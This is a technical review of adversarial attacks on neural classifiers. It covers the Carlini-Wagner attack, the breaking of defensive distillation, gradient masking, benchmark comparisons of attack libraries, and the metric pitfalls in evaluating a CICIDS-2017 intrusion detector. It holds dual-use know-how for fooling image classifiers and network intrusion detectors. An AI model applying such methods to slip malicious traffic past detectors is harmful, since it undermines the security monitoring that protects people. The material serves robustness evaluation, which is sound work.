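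The running time matters more to evaluators, who need thousands of adversarial examples, and to defenders who want to train on them. Rony and colleagues needed over 35 hours to run an untargeted CW attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, or about two minutes per image. Their own attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), took less than ten minutes and did slightly better. DDN doesn't have to search for a constant c. It turns the perturbation towards a misclassification while holding its length fixed, then shortens it after a success and lengthens it after a failure. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) suggests fixing c to make the CW attack faster, which has the drawback described above.

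Cinà and colleagues later compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. They scored each attack by how close it came, over a range of perturbation sizes, to the best result from any of the attacks, with 100% as a perfect score. Against an undefended CIFAR-10 network, three implementations of the CW L2 attack scored between 95% and 96%, and the best versions of DDN scored 98%. The L∞ version of the CW attack averaged 62.5% over the CIFAR-10 networks, which put it among the five worst L∞ attacks, and it was the slowest of those five. Jérôme Rony, who helped to design DDN, also co-wrote the benchmark, although its code and rankings are public. The limit of 2,000 passes also puts the CW attack at a disadvantage, because it could originally use 200,000 iterations on one input, so its scores depend on its efficiency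 as much as its power.

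## Image classifiers protected by defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner built their attack to test defensive distillation, a training method meant to make networks resistant to adversarial examples. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) had reported that the method cut an attack's success rate on handwritten digits from about 95% to 0.5%. The CW attack succeeded 100% of the time against distilled networks, with perturbations only moderately larger than those needed to fool an ordinary network.

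### How defensive distillation works

Distillation was first used to compress neural networks. A large network labels the training data with its class probabilities, and a smaller network learns from these labels. A badly written 7 might get the label "60% seven, 40% one", which carries more information than "seven". Papernot and colleagues wanted to make a network harder to attack, not smaller, so they made both networks the same size.

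Their method divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of class i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, and T = 1 gives the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. For example, two logits that differ by 2.4 give 92% and 8% at T = 1, but 50.6% and 49.4% at T = 100. The procedure has four steps.

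1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels at temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on the training data, still at temperature T, and record its probabilities as "soft labels".
3. Train a second network of the same shape on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new inputs.

Attacks use gradients, so a network whose output barely responds to small input changes should be harder to attack. Papernot and colleagues showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the output less sensitive to every input value. They expected this low sensitivity to remain in the network's weights after step 4, but called this an intuition that needed further analysis.

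Defensive distillation was tested with JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount and was limited here to altering 112 input values. The attack tried to move each of 100 images into each of the nine wrong classes, making 900 attempts per network.

| Temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
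| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation changed accuracy on unaltered images by at most 1.4 percentage points, so the defence seemed to have almost no drawbacks. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that other attacks might still work, but argued that the defence would not start an arms race because it was unclear how an attacker who knew about it could adapt.

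### Why the older attacks failed

The argument about sensitivity holds for fixed logits, but training changes them. It pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1, and because the softmax divides the logits by T, the network learns logits about T times larger to compensate. Step 4 then removes the division but leaves the logits large. Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured the effect on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The sum of the logits' absolute values (their L1 norm) averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a network distilled at T = 100.

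In the two-feature example from the previous section, multiplying the logits by 100 turns the margin of 2.4 into 240. The target class then has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁴. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores both the probability and its gradient as zero. An attack that follows this gradient cannot take its first step, even though the decision boundary has not moved.

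Papernot and colleagues had found that distillation at T = 100 increased the number of CIFAR-10 test images with an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ from 8 to 7,908 out of 10,000. They took this as a sign that the network had become smoother around its inputs, but a network can be almost perfectly flat around an input and still change its answer abruptly a short distance away.

L-BFGS and DeepFool fail because of rounding, as does the version of JSMA that Papernot and colleagues used, which works with probabilities. Carlini and Wagner explain that the version of JSMA that uses logits fails because it treats all changes in logits as equally important, even for a class whose probability is practically zero. If changing a pixel raised the target's logit by 10 and that of the least likely class by 15, the attack would not change the pixel, although doing so would help. Distillation magnifies all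 differences between logits, including these irrelevant ones.

In their short paper on distillation, Carlini and Wagner made JSMA work against distilled networks with two small changes. They divided the logits by T again before the softmax, which restored usable gradients, and they simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels, though they caution that they had tuned it for distilled networks. Dividing by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and they say they cannot explain why.

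### Results of the Carlini-Wagner attack

The CW attack avoids the rounding problem because its objective compares logits directly. Larger logits only require a smaller c, which the attack finds by searching.

Carlini and Wagner copied the network designs that Papernot and colleagues had used and distilled them at T = 100, the setting that had looked strongest. All three versions of the attack succeeded on every image. The table gives the mean distances for target classes chosen at random from the incorrect classes.

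| Distance | Data | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels changed) | MNIST | 16 | 19 |
| L0 (pixels changed) | CIFAR-10 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| L∞ | CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. The MNIST figures fit this conclusion better than the CIFAR-10 figures, where the mean L2 distance rose by about 80%. The gain is still small in absolute terms. An L∞ distance of 0.023 means no colour value had to change by more than about 6 of the 255 brightness steps, compared with about 3 for the ordinary network.

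Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. The mean L2 distance found by the CW attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). Raising the temperature therefore made JSMA fail more often without moving the adversarial examples further from the original images. This test covered only MNIST, so it does not explain why distances grew more on CIFAR-10.

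On ordinary networks, too, the CW attack usually found closer adversarial examples than older methods. With random targets on MNIST, it changed 16 pixels, while the better version of JSMA changed 45. With the easiest target on CIFAR-10, its mean L2 distance was 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. Its advantage was smallest under L∞, where the iterative gradient sign method did better with the easiest target on CIFAR-10 (0.0078, compared with 0.0092 for CW).

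For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner attacked Inception v3, an existing, undefended network, using 1,000 images that it classified correctly. All three versions again succeeded every time. With random targets, the L0 version changed 410 of the 89,401 pixels, or 0.5%, compared with 2% on MNIST. The mean L2 distance was 0.96. According to Carlini and Wagner, flipping the lowest bit of each pixel, which changes its brightness by one step, is enough to obtain any label. Their averages support this only for untargeted attacks, where the mean L∞ distance was 0.004, or one step. The mean was 0.006 for random targets and 0.01, or two to three steps, for the hardest targets. They did not distil an ImageNet network, so these results show the strength of the attack but do not test the defence.

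### Why the paper reports distance and not accuracy

Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful if it produced the target label, "no matter how much change was required". A success rate of 100% therefore means an accuracy of 0% on the attacked images. Both the ordinary and the distilled networks have 0% accuracy after the attack, so this measure cannot show whether distillation helped.

Other error rates fare no better. A network that sorts digits has no overall false positive rate, but one can treat each digit in turn as the positive class. If the attack succeeds on every image and the targets are random, the network never recognises a true 7, so the FNR for "7" is 100% and its F1 is zero. The network also labels about one in nine of the other digits as a 7, an FPR of about 11% if all digits are equally common. These rates follow from the choice of targets and are the same for every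 network on which the attack always succeeds. The useful information is in the distance. (With a limit on the change, accuracy becomes informative again, and the next section takes that up.)

Papernot and colleagues originally reported 0.45% success with at most 112 altered values, while the CW attack reached 100% without any limit. The missing limit does not explain this difference, because the L0 version of the attack changed an average of only 19 pixels on the distilled MNIST network, and 36 for the hardest targets.

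An attack can only give an upper bound on robustness, since a closer adversarial example may exist. A lower bound requires a proof that no adversarial example exists within some distance. Carlini and Wagner note that such a proof is much harder and that all earlier attempts had relied on approximations. The exact minimum distances described in the previous section were computed later, for a very small network.

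Papernot and colleagues defined robustness correctly, as the average size of the smallest change that leads to a wrong answer, but they estimated it with JSMA. On MNIST, their estimate rose from 1.55% of input values to 14.08%. The higher figure is about 110 of the 784 values, almost exactly the limit at which the attack stopped, so the increase probably reflects failed attempts more than a real gain in distance. The upper bound from a failed attack gives little information about the smallest change that would work, so a weak attack makes a network look robust.

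### The transfer test

Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples against an ordinary network and tried them on the distilled one. To make the examples more likely to transfer, they raised the confidence margin κ.

For a baseline, Carlini and Wagner trained two ordinary networks, each on half of the MNIST training data. The share of adversarial examples that transferred from one to the other rose steadily as the attack's confidence parameter, κ, increased from 0, and reached nearly 100% at κ = 20. When the second network was distilled, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40.

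The attacker set κ on the logits of an ordinary network in both tests, so the distilled network's inflated logits do not by themselves explain the difference. Distillation did not prevent the attack, but it apparently made transfer somewhat harder, so the attacker needed a larger perturbation.

Carlini and Wagner recommend testing every new defence by checking whether adversarial examples made on an unprotected network also fool the protected one. If they do, an attacker does not need the protected network's gradients. The test therefore also works on defences that block gradients completely, where a direct attack would fail and give a false impression of safety.

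### Misleading gradients after distillation

Papernot and co-workers later extended defensive distillation to deal with its numerical problems, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). The survey lists the method as an example of gradient masking, in which a defence denies attackers useful gradients but does not remove the adversarial examples.

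The problem turned out to be common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were said to withstand white-box attacks, but none had a formal proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partially, while staying within the perturbation limits specified for each defence.

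The seven defences masked their gradients in different ways, so attackers needed different methods to get around them. Some defences transformed the image with an operation that has no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression. The attacker can run the real operation when computing the network's output and substitute a similar, smooth function when computing the gradient. Others changed the image or the network at random, which made any single gradient unreliable, but the attacker can average gradients over many random draws. Others ran a long chain of computations in which gradients vanished or grew out of control. Against these, the attacker can search over a different variable or use a smooth substitute.

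Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. Its designers combined it with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack with an L∞ limit of 0.031. But adversarial examples transferred from another network lowered accuracy to 67%. A white-box attack should lower accuracy at least as much, so the designers' attack must have been failing. The attack by Athalye and colleagues lowered accuracy to 30%, well below the 47% they measured for a network with adversarial training alone. Adversarial training alone was one of the two defences whose claims they could not refute.

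Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients:

- attacks that take one step work better than attacks that take many;
- attacks without access to the model work better than white-box attacks;
- attacks with no limit on the change do not reach 100% success;
- random search finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none;
- a larger permitted change does not raise the success rate.

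They warned that the list might not cover every case. Researchers nevertheless began to treat a defence that showed none of the signs as safe. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, because some defences mask gradients without showing all five signs. A defence can also mask gradients without an obviously troublesome component. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in networks made entirely of smooth operations.

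Gradients can vanish without any defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), Mahmood, Verma and colleagues trained ordinary networks to tell filled from empty bubbles on scanned ballots. The task is so easy that the networks gave almost all the probability to one answer, and 32-bit arithmetic rounded the probabilities to exactly 1 and 0. For one network, the gradient was zero on the first step of a standard attack for all 1,000 test bubbles. Some networks seemed to resist even unlimited changes, which is the third sign on the list. Mahmood and colleagues solved the problem much as Carlini and Wagner had, by replacing cross-entropy with a loss based on differences between logits.

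New defences still fail for related reasons. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) adapted standard techniques to a recent defence and lowered its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. Adaptive attacks can also contain errors. An earlier version of their report had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the limit, and they had to correct the results.

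Some defences resist attacks better. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress and restore an image before classifying it. One failed under adaptive attacks, but those that restored images most realistically lost little accuracy. The literature review *Auto-ART* (2026) describes work on gradient masking as "still evolving" and finds no single test procedure that suits every kind of system.

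The same weakness has appeared in privacy research on attacks that try to reconstruct a model's training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) criticises researchers in that field for testing their gradient-altering defences only with fixed attacks.

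## Ordinary image networks: how attack settings change the measured accuracy

If there is no limit on how much it can change an image, the CW attack should reduce a network's accuracy to 0%. But Zarras, Kollarou and colleagues (2025) measured accuracies from 9% to 94% when they ran it on five ordinary, undefended image networks in *Testing the limits*. They also ran three other attacks, two of which had a fixed limit on the change. What we can conclude about the networks from these figures depends heavily on how they set up each attack.

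### Smallest change or fixed limit

While the CW attack looks for the smallest change that works, projected gradient descent (PGD) does as much damage as it can within a fixed limit ε. It works like the iterative gradient sign method but usually starts from a random point close to the original image. It repeats the step

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′, y)) )

Here L is the loss for the true class y, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the input, and α is the step size. If a value moves more than ε from the original, the projection Π returns it to that limit. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, a pixel that starts at 0.50 can rise to 0.54, then to 0.58, but then only to 0.60.

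PGD keeps raising the loss even after the network's answer has changed. It might reduce accuracy to 40% at one value of ε and 5% at another. A CW attack that reduces accuracy to 0% with no limit on perturbation size is not necessarily stronger than PGD.

The two attacks also often use different distances. PGD usually limits the L∞ distance, while the standard CW attack measures L2. An MNIST image has 784 values, so changing each by 0.1 gives an L2 distance of √784 × 0.1 = 2.8. That is well above the 1.76 that CW needed on average for random targets on an ordinary MNIST network.

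### From distances to accuracy at a limit

If both attacks use the same distance, an evaluator can convert the CW results. Let dᵢ be the smallest successful change found for input i, with dᵢ = 0 if the network was already wrong. Then

accuracy at ε = (number of inputs with dᵢ > ε) / (number of inputs)

Suppose CW finds the following distances for ten images: 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.2.

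| Limit ε | Images still classified correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 9 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 6 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 30% |
| 1.0 | 1 | 10% |
| none | 0 | 0% |

Cinà and colleagues call a plot of accuracy against ε a security evaluation curve. Running CW once per image gives the whole curve, while a PGD run at a fixed ε gives one point on it. Accuracy falls to 50% at the median distance, here 0.35, and the area under the curve equals the mean distance, here 0.45. *Foolbox* (2017), which introduced the software library of that name, treats the size of the smallest successful change as the most comparable measure of robustness.

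Fixed-limit attacks can also be used to find the smallest successful change to each image. For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues ran these attacks at one value of ε, then doubled it after a failure or halved it after a success until they had one limit that was too small and one that was large enough. They narrowed the gap by binary search and could then compare the smallest successful change with the result from CW.

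For a detector with two classes, doing the same calculation separately for each class gives the error rates. Suppose the inputs with distances 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 are malicious and the other five are benign.

| Limit ε | FNR | FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 40% | 30% |

At ε = 0.5, the attacker can get every malicious input past the detector, although accuracy is still 30%. With more than two classes, the FNR for a class is measured the same way, but the FPR requires a targeted attack. For the class "7", for example, the evaluator needs to find the smallest change that makes the network classify each image of another digit as a 7.

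All these accuracies are upper limits on the network's true accuracy under attack. If a weaker attack needed changes 1.5 times as large for the same network and the same ten images, the evaluator would report 80% instead of 60% at ε = 0.25, and 50% instead of 30% at ε = 0.5.

### Five networks under four attacks

Zarras and colleagues used five networks and the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST datasets. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. The simplest network has three fully connected layers and treats an image as a flat list of numbers. The other four are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image. LeNet and Simple CNN are small, while MobileNetV2 and VGG11 are deeper.

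Each attack was run five times with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source library, and the results were averaged. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) had an L∞ limit of 0.2. PGD had a limit of 0.1 and took 40 steps of 0.001. DeepFool could run for up to 100 iterations. CW could run for up to 10, with a confidence margin of 0.1.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for MNIST / Fashion-MNIST / CIFAR-10. Zarras and colleagues published the starting accuracies and the changes, and the accuracy after each attack is the sum of the two.

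| Network | Before | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 92 / 87 / 39 | 24 / 33 / 15 | 59 / 63 / 7 | 1 / 11 / 12 | 81 / 55 / 27 |
| LeNet | 91 / 82 / 48 | 80 / 39 / 19 | 90 / 57 / 11 | −2 / 10 / 21 | 85 / 54 / 30 |
| Simple CNN | 96 / 89 / 61 | 12 / 25 / 18 | 10 / 44 / 18 | 24 / 6 / 17 | 10 / 11 / 16 |
| MobileNetV2 | 96 / 84 / 18 | 88 / 19 / 15 | 93 / 9 / 7 | 0 / 30 / 7 | 79 / 9 / 13 |
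| VGG11 | 96 / 87 / 50 | 92 / 27 / 19 | 81 / 13 / 12 | 3 / 9 / 19 | 94 / 74 / 35 |

The starting accuracy of −2% reported for LeNet on MNIST is probably a misprint, since accuracy can't be negative and the published misclassification rate of 6% implies an accuracy of about 94%.

The next table gives F1 and the misclassification rate before and after the CW attack, again in per cent and in the same order.

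| Network | F1 before | F1 after | Misclassified before | Misclassified after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 91 / 85 / 35 | 79 / 53 / 26 | 7 / 12 / 60 | 18 / 44 / 72 |
| LeNet | 93 / 81 / 45 | 85 / 53 / 28 | 6 / 17 / 51 | 12 / 45 / 69 |
| Simple CNN | 97 / 88 / 59 | 10 / 10 / 15 | 3 / 10 / 38 | 89 / 88 / 83 |
| MobileNetV2 | 96 / 83 / 13 | 77 / 9 / 11 | 3 / 14 / 81 | 20 / 89 / 86 |
| VGG11 | 96 / 87 / 48 | 94 / 72 / 32 | 3 / 12 / 50 | 5 / 25 / 65 |

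The misclassification rate and F1 add little to the accuracy figures here. The misclassification rate is 100% minus accuracy, apart from rounding and occasional misprints, and F1 after the attack is always within three points of accuracy.

The average probability that a network gives to the true class is a more useful measure. On MNIST, PGD and CW both reduced Simple CNN's accuracy to 10%, but the network gave the true class an average probability of only 12% after PGD, compared with 36% after CW. This difference would be expected if CW stops soon after crossing the decision boundary and PGD continues. *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?* (Li, Wang and Wu, 2020) likewise reports that examples from L2 attacks tend to lie close to the boundary, while those from L∞ attacks are usually far from it.

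### Do simpler networks hold up better?

Zarras and colleagues conclude that simpler networks occasionally did better than more complex ones. However, they contradict themselves about CW, writing in their results that it mainly harmed simpler models and in their discussion that it seemed more effective against complex ones such as MobileNetV2. Their table supports neither statement. Simple CNN did worst on MNIST and VGG11 did best on all three datasets, but the fully connected network beat MobileNetV2 on all three.

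They suggest that simple networks resisted CW because the attack "does not rely heavily on gradients". That cannot be right, since CW computes a gradient at every step. The more likely explanation is that the attack had not finished. Ten iterations is a thousandth of what Carlini and Wagner allowed for each value of c. With Adam and a learning rate of 0.01, ten steps move the variable w by roughly 0.1. A mid-grey pixel then changes by about 0.05, and a nearly black pixel with a brightness of 0.01 by about 0.002. Most of an MNIST image is black. (The exact reach depends on how an implementation chooses its steps.)

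VGG11's 94% accuracy on MNIST is therefore weak evidence of robustness. CW succeeded every time when Li and colleagues ran it on their own VGG11 network. DeepFool, which had more iterations, also reduced the accuracy of Zarras and colleagues' VGG11 to 3% on MNIST. With enough steps, CW should reduce it to near zero as well.

PGD had a similar problem. Forty steps of 0.001 can move a pixel by at most 0.04 from where the attack starts, so without a random start PGD could not reach its limit of 0.1. FGSM moved pixels by up to 0.2 in one step. In six of the fifteen combinations of network and dataset, FGSM left a lower accuracy than PGD. The unequal settings are enough to explain this, although Athalye and colleagues list better results from one-step attacks than from iterative ones as a sign of misleading gradients.

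A small drop in accuracy can also look like resistance to the attack when the network was badly trained and had little accuracy to lose. MobileNetV2 lost only five percentage points on CIFAR-10 under CW, but it started at 18%, and guessing among ten classes would give 10%. VGG11 started at 50% on CIFAR-10, whereas Li and colleagues' version reached 84%.

Some of the results allow a limited comparison. Any PGD example within 0.1 is also within 0.2, so the lower of the FGSM and PGD accuracies is an upper limit on a network's accuracy at an L∞ limit of 0.2. On Fashion-MNIST, that gives 39% for LeNet, 33% for the fully connected network, 25% for Simple CNN, 13% for VGG11 and 9% for MobileNetV2. The simpler networks rank higher here, but on MNIST the same calculation gives 88% for MobileNetV2 and 10% for Simple CNN, so simplicity alone does not explain the differences. A stronger attack could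 also change the order, for example by lowering LeNet's accuracy much more than VGG11's.

Zarras and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune the attacks to each network, and that doing so could have made them more effective, particularly against MobileNetV2 and VGG11. Testing their conclusion would require running CW until it succeeded on nearly every image and comparing the distances. It would also help to train several copies of each network, because repeating an attack five times shows how much the attack varies but not how much trained copies of a network differ.

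### How software weakens the attack

Most evaluators use a library's version of the CW attack, and the default settings vary widely. The file *l2 attack*, based on Carlini's code, allows 10,000 iterations for each of 9 values of c, starting at 0.001, for a maximum of 90,000 iterations. MindSpore's *carlini_wagner* defaults to 1,000 iterations for each of 5 values, starting at 0.01, for a maximum of 5,000. Defaults can also change between releases. Foolbox ran the DDN attack for 10 steps by default in an older release and for 100 in a later one. An evaluator who reports only "default settings" should therefore at least name the version.

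A short search for c can fail even if each run has plenty of iterations. Rony and colleagues found that the best c is as high as 32 for some MNIST images. A five-step search that starts at 0.01 and doubles c after each failure only reaches 0.16, so it will probably fail on images that need a much larger c and wrongly count them as robust. Multiplying by ten instead would reach 100 but leave no steps for finding a smaller c that also works, so the search would overestimate how much the images must change to fool the network.

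Zarras and colleagues describe setting only the confidence margin and the number of iterations in ART's version, which suggests they left the search for c at the library's defaults.

AttackBench shows how much the choice of library can affect the measured accuracy. Cinà and colleagues ran several versions of the L2 attack on the same CIFAR-10 networks, with no limit on how much the attack could change each image. The table shows the accuracy left after the attack, calculated from their success rates.

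| CW implementation | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network | Network with masked gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.8% | 92.4% | 65.5% |
| Foolbox | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial Library | 0% | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| CleverHans | 0% | 0.8% | 40.2% |
| torchattacks | 0% | 27.1% | 48.6% |
| ART | 0.5% | 38.8% | 63.1% |

The adversarially trained network's measured accuracy under an unlimited attack was 38.8% with ART's version and 0% with Foolbox's. On the network with masked gradients, ART's version caused new misclassifications on only 2.4% of the test set. Testing only the undefended network would not have revealed these differences, because every version had a nearly perfect success rate on it.

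These results reflect both the libraries' defaults and AttackBench's cap of 2,000 passes per image. Cinà and colleagues shortened the CW attack to fit this cap. The cap limited ART's version more than the others, because ART computes the gradients of two logits separately and so needs two backward passes where one would do. On the adversarially trained network, it used 1,523 of its 2,000 passes for gradients. The cap cannot fully explain the torchattacks result, since that version stopped after about 1,100 passes.

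A success rate of 100% does not prove that an implementation works well either. On the undefended network, the Foolbox and torchattacks versions both succeeded every time, but their optimality scores were 95.8% and 65.3%. Cinà and colleagues calculate this score as

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

where ρ is accuracy before the attack, A is the area under the attack's accuracy curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the curve that combines the best results of all attacks. The limit ε₀ is the point at which the combined curve reaches zero. For the ten distances above, ρ is 0.9, ε₀ is 1.2 and A* is 0.45. The weaker attack, with changes half as long again, has an area of 0.60 and scores (1.08 − 0.60) / (1.08 − 0.45), or 76%. A score of 65.3% therefore points to changes well above the minimum. In an extreme case, Adversarial Library's L∞ version of CW fooled another adversarially trained network on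 every image but scored 0.6%, because the changes it needed were so large.

Other attacks have the same problem. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues warn that libraries often rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code. One of their examples is APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Under the L1 distance on CIFAR-10, its optimality was 90.9% with the original code and 26% in ART. ART's version restarted five times instead of once, so it used up its allowance before it could try smaller limits.

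### What has replaced CW as the standard test

For image networks, researchers now usually test a claim of robustness with AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020. It combines four attacks: two versions of APGD; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error; and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients and so can still work when they are misleading. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network withstands all four, so if one attack fails to find an error, another still can.

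AttackBench supports combining attacks. None of the implementations found the smallest known change in every case, and the best L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 had an average optimality of 92.9%.

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks, uses AutoAttack as its common test and fixes one limit for each distance measure. On CIFAR-10, the usual L∞ limit is 8/255, or eight brightness steps. Cinà and colleagues object that a single limit is arbitrary. The network in the ten-image example has 60% accuracy at ε = 0.25 and 30% at ε = 0.5. Another network might misclassify two of the ten images before any attack and have distances between 0.3 and 0.45 for the other eight. Its accuracy would be 80% at ε = 0.25 and 0% at ε = 0.5, so it would rank higher than the first network at the smaller limit and lower at the larger one.

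The CW loss has lasted better than the full attack. An evaluator can run PGD with the difference of logits in place of cross-entropy, which combines CW's more reliable gradients with a fixed limit and needs no search for c. One version of APGD in AutoAttack uses a close relative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

( max over i ≠ y of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ᵧ ) / ( Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎ )

The numerator is the untargeted CW loss with its sign reversed, because PGD maximizes its loss while CW minimizes its own. The denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies both by ten and leaves the ratio unchanged, which removes the dependence on scale that affects c and κ in the CW attack.

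The choice of loss can make a large difference. On ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues measured an optimality of 36.2% for L2 and 39.1% for L∞ with the original APGD code, which used cross-entropy. Adversarial Library's version, which uses DLR by default, scored 95.9% and 97%. Cinà and colleagues did not test the loss separately from other differences in the code, so it may not account for the whole gap.

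DLR uses the third-largest logit, so it needs at least three classes. It is undefined for a detector that only separates malicious inputs from benign ones, but the plain CW loss still works there.

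## An intrusion classifier trained on CICIDS-2017

A network intrusion detector usually labels traffic as benign or malicious, so after an adversarial attack it matters whether its mistakes are false alarms or missed intrusions. Roshan, Zafar and Ul Haque (2023), in *A Novel Deep Learning based Model to Defend Network Intrusion Detection System*, ran the CW attack on such a detector, and its accuracy fell from 98.54% to 61.74%. They did not publish false positive or false negative rates. Their other figures imply that one of these rates rose to about 70% and the other stayed near 3%, but are not enough to determine which is which.

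### The detector and the four attacks

CICIDS-2017 is a public collection of network traffic that the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded over five days. Monday's recording contains only benign traffic, and the other days also contain attacks, such as attempts to overload a server. Each record uses 79 features, such as packet counts and average sizes, to describe a flow, which is the set of packets that two computers exchange in one connection.

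Roshan and colleagues used a subset of this data but do not give its size or its share of malicious flows. Their network has three hidden layers of 50, 30 and 10 neurons and a sigmoid output, which turns a raw score into a number between 0 and 1. They trained it for 50 passes through the training data and attacked it with ART, the IBM toolbox that Zarras and colleagues also used. According to Roshan and colleagues' pseudocode, each attack altered the whole test set, including the benign flows. They did not check whether real traffic could produce the altered features, a problem the next section discusses.

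The table shows their results in per cent.

| | Before | FGSM | JSMA | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.54 | 57.95 | 66.58 | 56.81 | 61.74 |
| Precision | 98.56 | 66.93 | 77.66 | 66.00 | 74.82 |
| Recall | 98.54 | 57.95 | 66.58 | 56.81 | 61.74 |
| F1 | 98.54 | 52.54 | 66.33 | 51.47 | 57.11 |
| AUC | 98.55 | 59.23 | 68.04 | 58.49 | 63.41 |

PGD and FGSM lowered accuracy more than CW did, and JSMA lowered it less. Roshan and colleagues conclude that CW, despite its reputation, had much the same effect as the others. But they do not report the limits they set for FGSM and PGD, any of the CW settings, or how much each attack changed the flows, so the table cannot be used to rank the attacks by strength.

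### Why the published recall equals accuracy

Recall is identical to accuracy in every column. In intrusion detection, recall normally means the share of malicious flows that raise an alarm, and there is no reason for it to match accuracy to two decimal places five times in a row. It always matches, however, if the software computes recall for each class separately and then averages the results, weighting each class by its size:

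weighted recall = Σ (n_c / N) × (k_c / n_c) = Σ k_c / N = accuracy

Here n_c is the number of inputs in class c, k_c is the number of those that the detector classifies correctly, and N is the total number of inputs. The class sizes cancel, leaving the share of all inputs that the detector classifies correctly.

The 61.74% recall is an average over both classes, and the table contains neither the FNR nor the FPR, so it does not support the conclusion that the detector missed 38% of attacks. The published precision and F1 must also be averages over both classes, so they do not describe the alarms alone.

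*SHIELD-IDS* (2026), which tests several detectors on the same collection under attack, also reports results this way, with recall equal to accuracy in every row. An undefended support vector machine has an accuracy of 86.5%, a precision of 74.82% and an F1 of 80.24%. A detector that assigned every input to one class would have exactly these scores if 86.5% of the inputs belonged to that class. Its weighted precision would be 0.865² = 0.7482, and its weighted F1 would be 0.865 × (2 × 0.865 / 1.865) = 0.8024. If that class is benign, this detector never raises an alarm. The defence that *SHIELD-IDS* proposes reaches 84.5% accuracy, which is lower than the 86.5% this constant answer would achieve.

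### Recovering the two error rates

The following rates are reconstructed, not reported by Roshan and colleagues. The calculation assumes that they computed the AUC from the detector's final yes-or-no answers, not its scores. Their pseudocode suggests this, because it passes the same predictions to the ROC curve and to a classification report, which needs class labels. The AUC before the attack is also almost identical to the accuracy, whereas an AUC computed from scores would usually be higher for such an accurate detector.

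A ROC curve based on yes-or-no answers has only one corner, and the area beneath it is the plain average of the two classes' recall. Let A be the larger class, p its share of the test set, and r_A and r_B the shares of each class that the detector recognises. For the CW attack,

p × r_A + (1 − p) × r_B = 0.6174 (accuracy)
½ (r_A + r_B) = 0.6341 (AUC)

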